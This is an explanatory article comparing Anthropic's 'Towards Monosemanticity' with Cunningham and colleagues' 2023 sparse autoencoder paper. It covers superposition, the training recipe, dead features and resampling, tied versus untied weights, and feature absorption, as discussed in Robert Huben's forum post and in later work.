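# Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" and the Cunningham et al. sparse autoencoders compared

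## The two papers, the post that compared them and the method they share

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal activity of a larger one into parts people can understand. In autumn 2023, two teams published evidence that the technique works on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported their results in September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Three of the five were with EleutherAI, a non-profit research collective. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) followed on 4 October with *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much longer paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

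Three days later, on 7 October 2023, Robert Huben published *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as Robert_AIZI. "Ours" refers to the September paper, which he co-wrote. He was listed as first author when that paper came out at a machine-learning conference the next year, so it is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). The post is short and mostly lists. Huben wanted to help readers see what the teams had done alike and differently, and perhaps to prepare for a later synthesis.

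He warned that the list might be incomplete and that, because he had not given Anthropic a chance to comment, he might have misrepresented its work, including by omission. He was least sure of the part on how Anthropic checked its results. In the comments he added that he had not worked on the training side of his own team's project, though much of the post is about training. Two of his co-authors read a draft. The post is a fair-minded account from one side, so its claims about Anthropic's work need checking against Anthropic's paper.

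The post comparing the two papers received 136 points on the forum, and one commenter asked for more posts in the same format, including for theoretical research. Another asked whether the encoder and decoder should share their weights, and got the most technical replies on the page.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each place in the network, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Nearly all language models are transformers, and two places in a transformer matter here. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The MLP layer passes each token's vector through a wider layer of neurons, and its activation vector holds one number per neuron.

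Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time often fails to explain the layer. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is no reason to start with single coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random invertible linear transformation to the vector there, undo it in the weights that come next, and have an identical model with completely different coordinates.

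Both papers explain polysemantic neurons with the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents each feature of its input (being in Korean, say) as a direction in the space of activation vectors, and it has more features than dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular, because n dimensions have room for only n perpendicular directions. But they can all be almost perpendicular, because the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

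The paper's small example has five features and two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon.

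The drawback is interference. If one feature of the pentagon is active with strength 1, the resulting vector has a component of 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along each of the two far ones, although none of those four features is active. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative values, and adding a small negative offset before the ReLU removes the 0.31 as well. This works as long as few features are active together. When several are active at once, the false values add up and the network can no longer separate them from real ones.

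Sparsity also makes it possible to recover the features from the activation vectors. If only one of the five features is ever active at a time, the vectors lie along five rays from the origin, and a scatter plot of the two-dimensional data could show all five directions. If all five vary at once, the points spread across the plane. Huben's explainer of June 2023, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, describes a similar case as a game in three dimensions. One player secretly picks the three coordinate axes as features and gives the other player points in which at most two features are active. The points lie on three planes, and the features are the lines where those planes meet.

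Nobody can plot 512 dimensions, so finding the directions in them requires an algorithm. Mathematicians have long studied a related problem called compressed sensing, in which they recover a long vector from a shorter projection of it. This is possible when the long vector is mostly zeros. But compressed sensing assumes that the researcher knows the projection, and *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that this is unrealistic for a neural network. The researcher has to learn both the directions and how active each one is. This larger task is called sparse coding or dictionary learning, where the dictionary is the full set of directions.

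### The recipe

Both teams ran a language model over text from the Pile, a large public corpus, and stored the activation vectors from one place in the network. They then trained an autoencoder, a network whose task is to reproduce its own input, on those vectors. Write x for one activation vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias vector b, and applies a ReLU:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

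The result f is the hidden layer. It usually has more entries than x, and each entry says how active one learned feature is. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, one direction dᵢ for each learned feature:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

(Anthropic's version adds a further bias here.) Training adjusts the matrix, the biases and the directions to make the following loss small on average over the data:

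L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the L1 norm of the hidden values, which is the sum of their absolute values. The L1 norm is a substitute for the number of active features, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly. The loss does not measure meaning and nobody labels the data, so researchers have to check after training whether the directions are interpretable.

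The penalty applies only to the hidden values, so training could lower it by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge. Both teams prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

The number λ sets the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. At zero, the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct, with no limit on how many hidden units are active. As λ rises, fewer features are active on each token and the reconstruction gets worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that this trade-off is smooth, with no bump or knee in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. They took that as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. I share their caution, since a smooth average over thousands of features could hide sharp changes in individual ones.

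The two papers' values of λ are also not directly comparable, because Anthropic averages the squared error over the vector's entries, while the formula in the September paper sums it.

Anthropic tried several more powerful dictionary learning algorithms, but Bricken and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a simple autoencoder. It scales easily to billions of examples, and a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. The exact form of the compressed sensing problem is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not solving it, whereas an autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers. Huben's *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes the architecture in Anthropic's large follow-up study as almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier.

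### A common ancestor

*Toy Models of Superposition*, also from Anthropic, came out on 14 September 2022 and named dictionary learning as one way to deal with superposition and training models without it as another. Anthropic pursued both, but gave up on the second because training can favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even where there is no superposition. For example, suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together and each predicts a different next token, and the model has one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7.

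The autoencoder recipe first appeared in public in mid-December 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge (2022) of the AI safety company Conjecture. They built artificial activation vectors from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and tested whether an autoencoder with an L1 penalty would recover those directions. They measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one, then averaged the results. To their slight surprise, the match was close to perfect as long as the penalty's weight, λ, was neither too high nor too low. The workable range spanned almost a factor of ten. They also found that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the true directions, since with λ too low it rebuilt the vectors well from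 the wrong ones.

The results on a small, real language model with six layers looked so different from those in the artificial case that the three could not say whether they had found anything. Sharkey later called that part underwhelming and suspected that too little training was the cause.

Cunningham's team continued the work, with Sharkey as supervisor and co-author. On 2 June 2023 the team published *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), a replication of the artificial-data experiments, with open code because Conjecture's code was proprietary. It published more forum posts in June and July, on small transformers and on automated scoring of features, and then the paper in September.

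### How independent were the two results?

Huben calls the two papers a form of replication and believes each team was pleasantly surprised to learn of the other. He doesn't know how directly the interim report inspired Anthropic, but much of the answer is in print. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thank Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on their report. According to the June replication, Bricken, by then at Anthropic, had also already reproduced the result. Anthropic had its own autoencoder experiments under way when the report appeared, but Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group for concentrating on the approach, which was one of several at Anthropic.

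The teams were also in touch before publication. In its paper, Anthropic's team thanks Cunningham, Riggs (under the name Logan Smith), Huben and Ewart for detailed comments, and discusses an oddity that Huben had reported in one of the summer posts. In the September paper, Cunningham's team thanks Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to Anthropic's paper. By January 2025 Cunningham had co-authored a note on training methods in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

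The teams carried out their work independently, writing their own code and using different language models and layers. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the method does not depend on one implementation or choice of model. It is much weaker evidence for the assumptions they shared, such as the L1 penalty. Sharkey argued in a retrospective on the interim report that the penalty makes autoencoders systematically underestimate how active a feature is. A commenter checked this with a toy case in which an autoencoder with one feature has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess. The loss is lowest when the guess is 1.5. Both teams used this kind of penalty and both used the Pile, so comparing their results could not have exposed this problem or any caused by quirks of that dataset.

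One commenter under Huben's post saw a case of multiple discovery, with many teams racing for easy results, and concluded that slowing such research would require stopping all of them. The two papers are weak support for that view because both drew on the same earlier work. Sharkey's estimate that the interim report sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months is stronger support, since it suggests that others would soon have made the same progress without the report.

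The teams made different choices at nearly every step that their shared method leaves open. Cunningham's team worked mainly on the residual stream of existing models, while Anthropic worked on the MLP layer of a tiny model it trained for the purpose. Anthropic used far more data and, unlike Cunningham's team, revived features that had stopped activating. Cunningham's team used one weight matrix for both encoder and decoder, while Anthropic used two. The teams also used partly different tests to decide whether a learned feature meant anything.

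## What each team decomposed, how much data it used and how it handled dead features

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied two models from Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released for research. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained their own one-layer model, which has a residual stream of 128 dimensions and an MLP layer of 512 neurons.

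The autoencoder's input was a list of 512 numbers for both Pythia-70M and Anthropic's model. Anthropic's inputs came directly from a ReLU, so none were negative, whereas values in Pythia-70M's residual stream can be positive or negative.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | one-layer model of their own |
| Parameters without embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | about 200,000 |
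| Place in the model | residual stream | MLP layer |
| Length of activation vector | 512 and 1,024 | 512 |
| Expansion factor | mostly 2 | mainly 8, up to 256 |
| Training vectors | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Treatment of dead features | none | resampling |

Anthropic did not publish a parameter count for its model, so Huben estimated one in his post. Attention has four 128 by 128 weight matrices, or 4 × 128² = 65,536 weights. The MLP layer has one matrix that maps 128 numbers to 512 and another that maps 512 back to 128, or 2 × 128 × 512 = 131,072 weights. The total is 196,608, or about 200,000.

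The embedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores for each token, are far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, they add 2 × 50,000 × 128 = 12.8 million weights, bringing the total to about 13 million. Huben had to assume the vocabulary size and that the two embedding matrices are separate, but the figure of 200,000 doesn't depend on either assumption. The calculation behind that figure gives 18.9 million weights for Pythia-70M's six layers and 302 million for Pythia-410M's 24, close to the figures Huben lists. Without embeddings, Pythia-70M is almost 100 times as large as Anthropic's model, and Pythia-410M is about 1,500 times as large.

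### Why the teams chose different layers

Anthropic wanted a model this small. Its researchers had already analysed one-layer transformers with attention but no MLP layer, and their methods failed once they added an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues call the result the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand".

Anthropic's team chose a one-layer model for "Towards Monosemanticity". They expected such a small model to have fewer features, so that small dictionaries, which take less compute to train, might cover them all. The model's size also made it practical to train it on 100 billion tokens, far more than its size calls for, and they guessed that this would make its features cleaner. In a one-layer model, only linear maps and a normalisation step lie between the MLP activations and the scores for the next token, so doubling a feature's activity roughly doubles its contribution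 to those scores. Researchers can also work out from the weights which tokens a feature makes more likely.

Bricken and colleagues admit that this near-linearity is also a drawback, because it makes linear features more likely in their model than in deeper ones, so their results might not carry over. They point to work on multilayer models, including the September paper, as reassurance.

Another drawback of decomposing the MLP layer is that the weights after it compress its 512 activations into 128 numbers, so at least 384 of the 512 dimensions cannot affect the model's output. The autoencoder has to reconstruct them anyway, because its loss treats all dimensions alike. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, raised this problem after replicating the work on a model with the same proportions. He suggested training the autoencoder on the layer's output, after the compression.

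Cunningham's team chose the residual stream for the more practical reason that its training recipe worked best there. On MLP layers, many features were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, except in early layers. A feature could be scored if its activity varied within as few as 20 of 50,000 short text fragments.

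If fewer than half of a dictionary's 2n features survive, it has fewer than n working features for a layer of n neurons. It then can't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is much of its purpose. When the team scored features across all the MLP layers, it used an expansion factor of 1. Untied weights kept more features alive in these layers but did not solve the problem.

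### Dictionary size

Huben's post doesn't give the expansion factor, but he wrote the next year in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that his team had largely used a factor of 2. For Pythia-70M, that means 1,024 features. The September paper also reports results for factors from 0.5 to 8. Anthropic trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features and did most of its analysis on one with 4,096.

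A larger dictionary divides the model's activity more finely. Anthropic's 512-feature dictionary, for example, has one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three: one fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to plain text. The 16,384-feature dictionary has many more.

Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They infer that finding the "correct" number of features matters less than it might seem, because a small dictionary can summarize a large one. If so, the features in Cunningham's smaller dictionaries should be broader but still valid.

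But small dictionaries can also be misleading. Some of Anthropic's contained features that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, which was puzzling because the model can handle single tokens without its MLP layer. A researcher with only the small dictionary would have concluded that the layer detects the letter. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature split into many, each for "P" in a different context and with different effects on the prediction of the next token.

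### Training data

Huben says his team trained on 10 million tokens and Anthropic on 8 billion, or 800 times as many. His team's paper gives a range of 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which would make the ratio between 160 and 1,600. The team used 20 million vectors to compare dictionary sizes and about 7 million for an experiment on sentence completion, so 10 million is a reasonable round figure. A run took less than an hour on a single GPU.

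The teams also differed on reusing data. Cunningham's team usually trained on each vector one to three times, but ten times for the dictionaries in its main comparison with other methods. Anthropic's team took 250 vectors from each of 40 million passages, shuffled the resulting 10 billion, and trained for a million steps on batches of 8,192 without using any vector twice. It found that avoiding repetition was important for the best results.

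Anthropic's team writes that "scale really matters". Their direct evidence is a subjective judgement that features became sharper and easier to interpret with more data. For rare features, the number of examples also supports the claim. Anthropic's features typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. Ten million tokens contain about 10,000 examples of the most common of these features but only about 10 of the rarest, while 8 billion tokens contain about 8,000 examples of the rarest. Cunningham's team therefore had plenty of data for common features such as apostrophes, but could hardly have found the rarest ones in Anthropic's dictionary.

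### Dead features and resampling

A learned feature is active only when its encoder weights and bias produce a positive number. Otherwise the ReLU returns zero, and a small change to the feature's weights doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent cannot improve them. If this happens on every input, the feature is dead and stays dead unless changes elsewhere in the autoencoder revive it. The L1 penalty makes this more likely because it pushes every active feature towards zero, including features whose directions are not yet useful.

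Both teams had dead features. Anthropic's resampling procedure was as follows:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every feature that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each of these inputs a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to come up.
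4. For each dead feature, draw one input with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the feature's new decoder direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder weights the same way, at one fifth of the average length for live features, and set its encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's running averages of past gradients for all the weights and biases that have changed.

Each dead feature thus restarts on an input that the dictionary handles badly. Its short encoder vector makes it fire only weakly at first, so it disturbs the other features less. Bricken and colleagues found that this worked better than doing nothing or giving dead features new random weights. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged when they did it too often.

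Cunningham's team could not have used this schedule unchanged, because Anthropic's first resampling came after about 205 million vectors, more than most of Cunningham's runs processed in total.

In Anthropic's main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features were dead at the end of training, meaning they fired on none of 100 million tokens. Another 292, which the team calls an ultralow-density cluster, fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other odd properties. The researchers could interpret almost none of the features in such clusters, and more of them died with longer training. The team excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from its later analyses.

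In a comment that Anthropic published with its paper, Nanda reports that his replication had no dead features, but that more than half of its features fell into an ultra-low-frequency cluster. His cut-off was one token in 10,000, a hundred times higher than Anthropic's, so his share is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. He also used random weights to restart features, which may have contributed to the high share.

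The rare features had nearly identical encoder weights, though their decoder directions differed, and 95% of them fired on one input. The same encoder direction appeared when he trained with another random seed, which suggested that it reflected something in the language model. When he forced an autoencoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed along a different one.

In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for the direction Nanda found. A few of the language model's neurons are weakly active on all text. Anthropic's autoencoder subtracts a learned bias from its input, which leaves a constant, nonzero value for each of these neurons. A feature can lower its own activity on every input by giving these neurons weights of the opposite sign. The L1 penalty constantly pushes features that never find a useful direction to do this, and since the neurons are the same for all features,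 these features end up with similar directions. If this is right, Nanda's direction does reflect a fact about the language model, but the features that share it are just features that the L1 penalty suppressed.

It is less clear why Cunningham's MLP dictionaries had so many dead features. Bricken and colleagues list several causes of dead features, including a high learning rate and repeated passes over the same data. Cunningham's team repeated its data and used a learning rate of 0.001, 20 times the default Anthropic was recommending by April 2024.

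A more recent explanation concerns the average of the activation vectors. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split each vector x into the average μ over all tokens and the remainder. Before the ReLU, and with biases at zero, a feature with encoder weights w then has the value

w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token. If it is very negative, the second term can never lift the sum above zero, and the feature is dead before training starts. For a sample of 100,000 tokens, the predicted share of features that start dead is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the length of μ divided by the typical size of the variation around it. At γ = 1 the share is about one in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it is 39%.

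Dead features are a bigger problem in autoencoders that keep only the k most active features on each token, because a feature can also die by never ranking among the top k. In one such autoencoder on AlphaFold3, subtracting μ from the data reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

Anthropic's autoencoder began training with something close to subtracting the average activation from its inputs, while Cunningham's had no such step. MLP activations skew positive, so their average is not zero, and the missing subtraction may have caused some of the dead features in Cunningham's autoencoder. It is unlikely to explain all of them. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead features on every language model they tried, and Anthropic soon dropped the subtraction without the problem returning.

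### What changed after 2023

Anthropic first tried to replace resampling with "ghost grads", which give dead features an artificial gradient. These helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. By April 2024, Anthropic used neither method, because fewer than 1% of its features were dead at the end of training. It had changed the loss so that directions no longer needed a fixed length, and had begun increasing the sparsity penalty gradually at the start of training. Anthropic reported that the 2023 set-up had often produced many dead or nearly identical features in very wide dictionaries.

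The following month Anthropic published results on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, this time decomposing the residual stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) explains that the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so autoencoders need less compute to train and run. Compute had worried Anthropic in 2023, when it calculated that an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 100 on an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

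The other main reason was cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers. An autoencoder on a single MLP layer would capture only that layer's share, whereas the residual stream sums the contributions of all layers up to that point. Neither reason applied to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, so the earlier choice wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Dead features returned at this scale, making up about 2% of a dictionary of 1 million features, 35% of one with 4 million and 65% of one with 34 million. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only a little over four times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of these may have been extremely rare rather than dead.

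In January 2025 Anthropic described two further remedies for dead features. One is a small penalty on features that do not fire, which provides a gradient that pushes them towards firing again. The other is to set the encoder biases before training so that about 10,000 features fire on each input. In a dictionary of a million features, each one then starts out active on about 1% of inputs and can learn something before the sparsity penalty takes full effect. Resampling is still in use, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes it among the changes that substantially improved its baseline methods.

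Large public collections of autoencoders now routinely cover the residual stream, and some also cover other parts of the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of autoencoders for every layer and sub-layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2* for the newer Gemma 3 models, with autoencoders of between 16,000 and 1 million features for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at every layer. Its MLP autoencoders decompose the layer's output, as Nanda had suggested, rather than the neuron activations that Anthropic decomposed in 2023. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers only the residual stream, at all layers of seven models and mostly with an expansion factor of 16. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds attention and MLP outputs for related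 models.

*Gemma Scope 2* also includes transcoders. A transcoder has the same kind of sparse hidden layer as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates what the layer computes, while an autoencoder breaks down the activity at one point. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers are linear. This gives researchers working on deep models some of the convenience that led Anthropic to choose a one-layer model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream autoencoders for finding features linked to a behaviour, and transcoders for tracing how features combine into a computation.

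The amount of training data still varies widely. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists a budget of 8.2 billion tokens for EleutherAI's public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the smaller of Cunningham et al.'s two models. That is about as much as Anthropic used in 2023. Research papers often use less. For dictionaries of 65,536 features on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses 500 million tokens and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 1 billion. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses only five million tokens, with an expansion factor of 4, on several models including Pythia-70M.

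## One weight matrix or two

Cunningham's autoencoder has a single weight matrix M, with one row for each learned feature, and a bias b. It rebuilds an activation vector x as

x̂ = Mᵀ ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of M has length 1 and does two jobs. The encoder takes its dot product with x to compute how active the feature is, and the decoder adds the same row back in proportion to the result. Anthropic's autoencoder has a separate matrix for each job, W_e and W_d, and two biases:

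x̂ = W_d ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) + b_d

Huben's post writes this more simply, as x̂ = Vᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) + c. The two forms are equivalent, because

W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d)

so W = W_e, Vᵀ = W_d, b = b_e − W_e b_d and c = b_d. Subtracting b_d from the input therefore does nothing that the encoder's own bias couldn't do. The bias that Cunningham's version really lacks is c, at the output.

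### The extra bias and the penalty

The output bias c supplies whatever all activation vectors have in common. Suppose every vector contains the same component of length 3. Without c, the autoencoder has to build that component from learned features, so at least one feature is active on every token and adds about 3λ to the loss. With c, the component adds nothing to the loss. Bricken and colleagues found the bias necessary in toy problems whose data had such an offset. They started b_d at the geometric median of the data, a central point that outliers barely move. Anthropic later stopped subtracting the bias at the input. By the algebra above, this changed how training proceeds but not which functions the autoencoder can compute.

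The penalty coefficients are on different scales, because only Anthropic averages the squared error over the vector's n entries. Both teams sum the L1 penalty. Multiplying Anthropic's loss by n leaves its minimum where it was and gives

‖x − x̂‖² + nλ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

With n = 512, a coefficient of λ in Anthropic's loss corresponds to 512λ in Cunningham's. Cunningham's team used 0.00086 in its main comparison, which would be about 0.0000017 on Anthropic's scale.

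Even after this conversion, the numbers aren't comparable, because the strength of the penalty also depends on the length of the activation vectors. If every vector doubles in length, the squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so the same coefficient has half the effect. Anthropic addressed both problems in its January 2025 training recipe, which sums the squared error and rescales the data to an average length of √n, to make one coefficient mean the same thing across models of different sizes.

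### The case for tied weights

Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons for using one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very similar to, the direction that defines it. One matrix takes half the memory of two. Tying the weights also gives each feature a single direction instead of two candidates. They saw no loss of performance from tied weights on the residual stream, but some on MLP layers, where untied weights also kept more features alive.

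In the comments under *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben argued that tied weights make ablation cleaner. If a feature with unit direction d has an activity of 5 on an input, a researcher can remove it by subtracting 5d. When the encoder also uses d, its reading falls by 5(d·d) = 5, to exactly zero, and other features change only if their directions overlap with d. With untied weights, the encoder detects a different vector from the one the decoder adds, so removing one does not cleanly remove the other.

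This consistency doesn't require tied weights. Let w be the feature's row in the encoder. Anthropic's ablations subtract the decoder direction d, scaled by the feature's activity of 5, which lowers that activity by 5(w·d). The activity falls to zero if w·d = 1, which can be true even when w and d are different vectors. If w·d = 0.6, the feature still has an activity of 2 after the ablation.

Huben also thought tied weights were expressive enough. Without the biases and the ReLU, the autoencoder reproduces its input whenever MᵀM is the identity matrix, and many matrices have this property. But Cunningham's dictionaries for Pythia-70M cannot have it, because they have 512 columns and 1,024 rows of length 1. The diagonal entries of MᵀM therefore add up to 1,024, while those of the identity matrix add up to 512. Without the ReLU to set some features to zero, the reconstruction includes parts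 of the input more than once.

### The case for untied weights

Two features are enough to show the problem. Let their directions be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, and let the input contain only the first, so x = (1, 0). A tied encoder with zero bias reads d₁·x = 1 for the first feature and d₂·x = 0.8 for the second, which is absent. The decoder then produces

1 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.64, 0.48)

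instead of (1, 0). Now give the encoder its own rows, w₁ = (1, −4/3) and w₂ = (0, 5/3). Each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so they read 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. Each has length 5/3 and a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction, which makes the cosine between the two 0.6.

A negative bias only partly helps the tied encoder. A bias of −0.8 reduces the second feature's activity to 0 but also reduces the first's to 0.2. If both features have the same bias, −0.4 gives the best reconstruction, (0.92, 0.24), but the second feature still has an activity of 0.4.

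Untied encoders have limits too. The rows in the example have length 5/3, so they amplify random noise in the input by that factor. When features outnumber dimensions, an encoder row generally can't be perpendicular to every other feature's direction, so it can cancel only some of the overlaps.

Bricken and colleagues report that their trained autoencoders learned this kind of offset. Features with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that tilted away from each other, which the team interpreted as a way to prevent crosstalk. For example, the decoder directions of the three base64 features are close together, but their encoder rows are further apart. The team did not publish a controlled comparison with tied weights, and it described its support for untied weights and other design choices as intuition and anecdotal evidence.

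Aidan Ewart, a co-author of the September paper, argued similarly in the comments under Huben's post, against his own team's choice. He reported Cunningham's view that a tied encoder is closer to how an MLP layer might extract a feature, with a simple dot product, but he wasn't convinced. Untied weights let the encoder compute "the amount along A minus the amount along B", which he thought could remove noise if A and B overlap but never occur together. He also warned against maximizing expressive power, because Anthropic had found a stronger dictionary learning algorithm less useful despite its better reconstructions. Huben agreed with Ewart's answer and would have liked to settle the question with an interpretability measure, but didn't trust the existing ones enough.

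In his replication of Anthropic's work, Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction was 0.5, and he concluded that the weights should not be tied. He thinks the encoder learns the direction that best separates a feature from similar ones, while the decoder approximates the feature's true direction.

The weights differ, but the figure doesn't show that the difference is useful. For one overlapping neighbour to produce a cosine of 0.5, as in the two-feature example, its direction would need a cosine of 0.87 with the feature's own. The median may also include the very rare features, which made up more than half of his dictionary and had nearly identical encoder rows. If so, it partly measures a fault in training.

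Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report high alignment between encoder rows and decoder directions in autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They treat the encoder row as what a feature reads and the decoder direction as what it writes. In autoencoders for the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder rows match a coherent group of input tokens, while almost no decoder directions match a coherent group of output tokens. This difference gives only limited support for untied weights, because Llama uses different matrices for input and output tokens, so even a tied autoencoder could give different results on the two tests.

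### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (2024) offers a less welcome explanation for encoder directions that differ from their decoder directions. It describes learned features that seem to track a general concept but fail to fire on some of its instances. For example, one feature from the Gemma Scope autoencoders fires on tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A more specific feature for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" direction and adds both directions when it fires.

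The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) reproduces this with artificial data. The first experiment has four features in perpendicular directions and an autoencoder with four hidden units. When the features occur independently, an untied autoencoder recovers all four. The experimenters then made one feature, which occurs 5% of the time, appear only with another, which occurs 25% of the time.

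If the general feature has direction g and the specific one has direction s, an autoencoder that learned them separately would have two features active on an input of g + s, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the direction (g + s)/√2 lowers the penalty, because its activity is √2, or about 1.41. The feature for g must then be inactive on g + s. An encoder row of g − s achieves this, since it gives 1 on g alone and 0 on g + s. In the experiment, the general feature switched off, and the absorbing feature had an activity of 1.42.

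So the same subtraction can be right or wrong. In Ewart's case, A is absent when B is present, so subtracting B removes a false reading of A. In absorption, the general feature is present whenever the specific one is, so the subtraction removes a true reading. A cosine well below 1 between a feature's encoder row and its decoder direction can occur in either case. In the absorbing solution, this cosine is 0.71 for both features, and the dot product of each encoder row with its decoder direction is exactly 1.

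Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied by about 10%, its learned feature still fired on some inputs that contained both features, but with an activity of 0.2 or less. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the learned general feature still fired, with an activity of 0.61, under a small penalty but did not fire under a larger one.

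Tying the weights removed the gaps, because a tied encoder can't subtract s from its row for g without also subtracting it from the direction the decoder adds. The experimenters repeated the test with ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair of directions had a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.1. The tied autoencoder recovered all ten directions, while the untied one still showed absorption, but the tied autoencoder's reconstruction error was no longer zero. They had not yet tried tied weights on a real language model and expected a higher error there too.

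One commenter called untied weights "a weird hack" but warned that autoencoders on real problems become much less sparse without them. The commenter also noted that most features learned with untied weights are interpretable and useful, and wondered whether both designs are the wrong way to infer sparse features. The post's author answered that sparsity gained through absorption is no benefit. A model might also have features that are active much of the time, such as one for nouns, and an autoencoder should recover those rather than be as sparse as possible.

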